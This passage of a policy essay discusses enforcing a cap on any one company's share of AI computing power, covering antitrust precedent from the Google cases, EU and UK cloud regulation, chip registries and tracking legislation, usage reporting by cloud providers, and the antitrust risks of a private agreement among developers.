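If the judge had ordered a sale, those five to eight years would have ended between 2031 and 2034, nine to twelve years after the government sued. Appeals could have added more time. According to Digiday's *Why Google's ad business escaped a breakup*, a higher court would almost certainly have suspended the order while Google appealed.

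Brinkema also rejected the main practical argument for separation, which is that a regulator need not keep watching a company that has left the business. She thought the government's case came down to distrust of Google and "an unrealistic desire for certainty". She chose supervision instead, by a monitor who will have access to Google's documents, employees and source code. The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* reports that the order will last six years, not the 15 the government wanted.

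Macpherson argues in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too* (2026) that the order will leave Google's control of the market in place. According to Constantin's *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (2026), the European Commission also took a different view from the American court, saying that only a sale of part of the business would fix the same conduct.

Conduct rules can be slow as well. In the search case, the court ordered Google to share data and search results with rivals. Koenig's *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026) reports that the arrangements were still not ready nearly a year after the final order. The appeals are unresolved six years after the government sued, and Koenig's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* (2026) says the two sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

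To split the AI stack through the courts, the US government would start from a weaker position than it had against Google, because owning several layers is not illegal in itself. It would have to prove a violation and then connect it to the company's power. A statute would remove both requirements, since Congress can ban owning several layers without showing that anyone abused that ownership.

The engineering work would remain, and the 12 months that Ramzanali's bill allows looks short beside five to eight years. A new cloud company could formally meet the deadline by buying technical services from its former parent until it had its own systems, as many spin-offs do. Until then, the two companies would share systems, and somebody would have to check what information passed between them. If the world's AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year in the meantime, it would be nearly 100 times larger after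 five years.

### Where regulators stand in late 2026

No American agency has followed up the FTC's partnership study with a case to separate the layers. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) called the study's significance uncertain because the Trump administration was shifting the FTC's priorities towards American leadership in AI. On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed a new investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that it concerns risks to consumers, not the partnerships.

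The European Commission has gone further, mostly with rules on conduct. In 2024 its competition staff published a policy brief that looked at the whole generative AI stack, from chips to applications. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses under the Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on very large platforms it calls gatekeepers. In June 2026 it took the preliminary view that both were gatekeepers, although The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that neither met the law's numerical thresholds for users and revenue. The Commission puts Amazon's share of the European cloud market at 30 per cent and Microsoft's at 25, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change*.

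The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* reported that the Commission was drafting a final decision for November and that the date could slip. TechRadar's article describes the decision as still some weeks away. After the decision, the companies would have six months to make their services work with competitors' products, make it easier for customers to leave, and stop favouring their own products. They would not have to sell anything. The act lets the Commission order a break-up only for systematic violations, which normally means at least three decisions against the same company in eight years.

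Britain's competition authority said in October 2026 that Amazon and Microsoft should do more to let customers switch clouds. The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip* reports that the authority did not open a formal cloud investigation but kept the option under review. The authority also proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which could lead to action on how the company bundles its products, and plans to decide by February. It will look at whether competitors' AI tools can compete there with Microsoft's assistant, Copilot.

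### Counting chips

A cap on ownership needs a registry of chips. The manufacturer would give each chip an identifier and report its sale, and every later owner would report where the chip was and whether it had been resold or scrapped. Sastry and colleagues have suggested an international registry like this, but none exists. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have required companies approved under it to file similar reports twice a year.

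Tracking chips is a practical way to enforce a cap on computing power because few companies make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. *The Closing Window* predicts that governments will find new chips considerably easier to track than chips already sold.

Old chips soon make up a small part of total computing power, which helps with enforcing a share cap. At the growth rates given earlier, a registry that recorded only new chips would cover 60 to 70 per cent of the total after one year and 84 to 91 per cent after two.

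Hidden chips are also less of a problem for a share cap than for a ban on large training runs. Suppose somebody hid 100,000 H100s, half a per cent of all AI compute at the end of 2025. Running at a quarter of their top speed, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 11 hours and break the ban that Scher and colleagues propose, but the same chips would add only half a percentage point to their owner's share.

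The regulator wouldn't need exact figures from China either. Chinese companies held about 5 per cent of the total. If they really held twice as much, an American company that appeared to own 20 per cent would own about 19. Such errors would matter more if China's share grew. Governments may also refuse to report chips in military data centres, and the UN board warns that even a site's location or capacity can reveal other secrets.

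Evading a cap would mostly involve hiding who owns the chips, through unreported resales or companies that look independent. American authorities already look for this when they enforce export controls, and tax and money-laundering investigators do similar work. Several per cent of the world's compute would be hard to hide this way, because big data centres need power connections, suppliers and staff.

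### Watching how companies use them

To enforce a cap on use, the regulator would rely on cloud providers. The UN board describes a reporting system in which a developer tells its government, or an international body, before it trains a highly capable model. The cloud provider checks that the developer has done so before supplying the chips. At first this would apply only to very large training runs. The board considers the system technically feasible and notes that other industries already do comparable checks. Banks, for example, have to verify their customers' identities.

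A share cap would need more than a notice before each large training run, because it also covers experiments and the use of finished models. Each cloud provider would report how many chip-hours every large customer had used, and the regulator would add them up. Cloud companies already measure this for billing. Developers with their own data centres have no outside provider, so they would have to keep logs for an auditor, as Dean and Larsen propose. Dean and Larsen's estimate of a 6 per cent error assumes extra checks.

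The law would also have to specify the period over which it measures a lab's share. Suppose the invented industry, where the world has 100 units of compute, has a 15 per cent cap and the regulator averages use over 180 days. Lab C could use 10 units for 150 days and 40 units for the other 30 days, and its average would be exactly 15. If 100 units stand for the world's chips at the end of 2025, a month on 40 units is enough for a training run about ten times larger than the largest known one. Measuring only on fixed reporting days would be worse, since a lab could cut its use on those days. A limit on average use combined with a higher limit on peak use would prevent most of this.

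A lab could try to get around the cap by renting through resellers or related companies, so providers would have to find out who is behind each large customer. The lab could also rent in a country that doesn't take part. The UN board names renting abroad as a way around checks that rely on tracking shipments or locating chips.

The United States has some control over foreign data centres that use American chips. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. A data centre operator may also need one if it starts serving such a company with chips it already has. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed,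 would let the department require licences for remote use itself. The rule depends on which companies use the chips, not how much each uses, but Congress could extend it by requiring foreign buyers of American chips to report how much computing power their large customers use.

### Verification inside the chip

The self-verifying chips that Aarne and Petrie propose for agreements between states would also make a domestic regulator less dependent on company records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one. Manufacturers would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which would read everything going in and out. This processor could sign claims about the chip's approximate location or the amount of computation that went into a model. Processors in different machines could combine their results,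 so an inspector might learn that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP without seeing the exact figure or the model. If someone opened the case, the chip would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign anything. The processor could also disable the chip if its owner didn't install regular updates, for example every three months.

The authors are confident that some version of the design is possible, but several technical problems remain, and early versions might be less secure and enforce only simple rules. Expert estimates in the UN board's brief range from production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Even if the design worked, it would take a few years for enough of the world's chips to have it.

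Some simpler tools are closer to being ready. The newest AI chips support confidential computing, which lets two parties run code that both have checked without seeing each other's data. In April 2025 Nvidia's version did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, which include nearly all frontier training, though the company had suggested that its next generation would. Owners could also fit existing data centres with tamper-detecting meters that record power use and the traffic between chips. The meters could show roughly how hard the chips were working, but not what they were working on.

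A cap on domestic companies could start without any of this, because a government can fine or prosecute a company that files false records. Two rival states have no court above them, so they would need the hardware much more.

### Chip tracking in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China, would be the first American law to require location checks for AI chips in general. According to Eastland's *US Congress Moves Closer to Tougher Curbs on Nvidia*, it would direct the Commerce Department to require a tracking or inventory mechanism for exported advanced AI chips. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, together with the AI Overwatch Act, which limits chip sales to China, and the Match Act, which restricts chipmaking equipment. None of the three is law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill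 every year for half a century. Shortly before the agreement, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted an advocate of AI safety rules who put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65 per cent.

The department could choose among inspections, statements by the owner and location signals. With location signals, a chip answers messages from computers at known positions, and the delay in its replies shows the farthest it can be from them. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives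 had told him they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this. It has since announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of chips for government audits.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, and it lists "periodic" inspections as an option without requiring them to be unannounced. Rehman, who has no legal training, compares this unfavourably with nuclear inspections. The department could fix the problem when it writes the detailed rules.

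Even a strict version would provide only part of the information needed to enforce a cap. It covers only exported chips, while about three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and it aims to show where a chip is, not who owns or uses it. Congress could start a registry by extending it to domestic chips and recording each chip's owner.

### Why companies can't simply agree on a cap

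The leading developers could agree among themselves, without legislation, to stay below a certain share of computing power, but that might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to produce less is one of the clearest examples. Companies that break the law can be fined up to $100 million and face private lawsuits for triple damages, and executives can go to prison.

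Amodei's proposal to "pace the frontier" raised the question in September 2026. His first step, letting outside evaluators work inside each company, needs no agreement among competitors. His second step would require developers in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits, possibly including limits on training compute. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules.

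The law firm Holland & Knight explains that much depends on how a court classifies the agreement. If its only purpose is to restrict output, the court rules it illegal without weighing its benefits, and a safety motive is unlikely to save it. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, the court weighs the benefits and harms to competition. An agreement to slow down together is much riskier than one to jointly fund safety research while each company sets its own schedule. A private compute cap looks like the riskier kind, because the companies would be agreeing to limit how much they buy or use of their main input.

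Safety arguments have failed in antitrust cases before. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-reducing equipment, and they settled by promising not to. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers would say that, unlike the carmakers, they were cooperating to protect the public, but they would have to persuade a court of that after taking the legal risk.

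The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research projects some antitrust protection. A court has to weigh their benefits, and if they notify the government, private plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. Holland & Knight considers this protection partial. The law was written for companies that do research together, not for companies that agree to do less. The Justice Department can also say in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge an agreement, but that wouldn't stop a state or a competitor from suing.

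The safest solution is a law that sets the cap itself, because a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with anyone. Companies may also lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust rules. The law would have to let an agency collect sales records from chipmakers, inventories from owners and usage records from cloud providers and private data centres. The agency would also need the power to publish the total, order a company to stop adding chips and tell cloud providers to stop serving it. To cover chips abroad, Congress could make reporting a condition of export licences.

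Congress could instead exempt agreements that a government agency has approved. The Defense Production Act offers a model. It lets companies use a government-approved voluntary agreement as a defence in an antitrust case, and officials supervise the meetings. An exemption for compute would have to exclude discussions of prices or customers, and an expiry date would force Congress to decide whether the companies still needed it. The agency should also be able to reject a cap that the largest developers had set to suit themselves.
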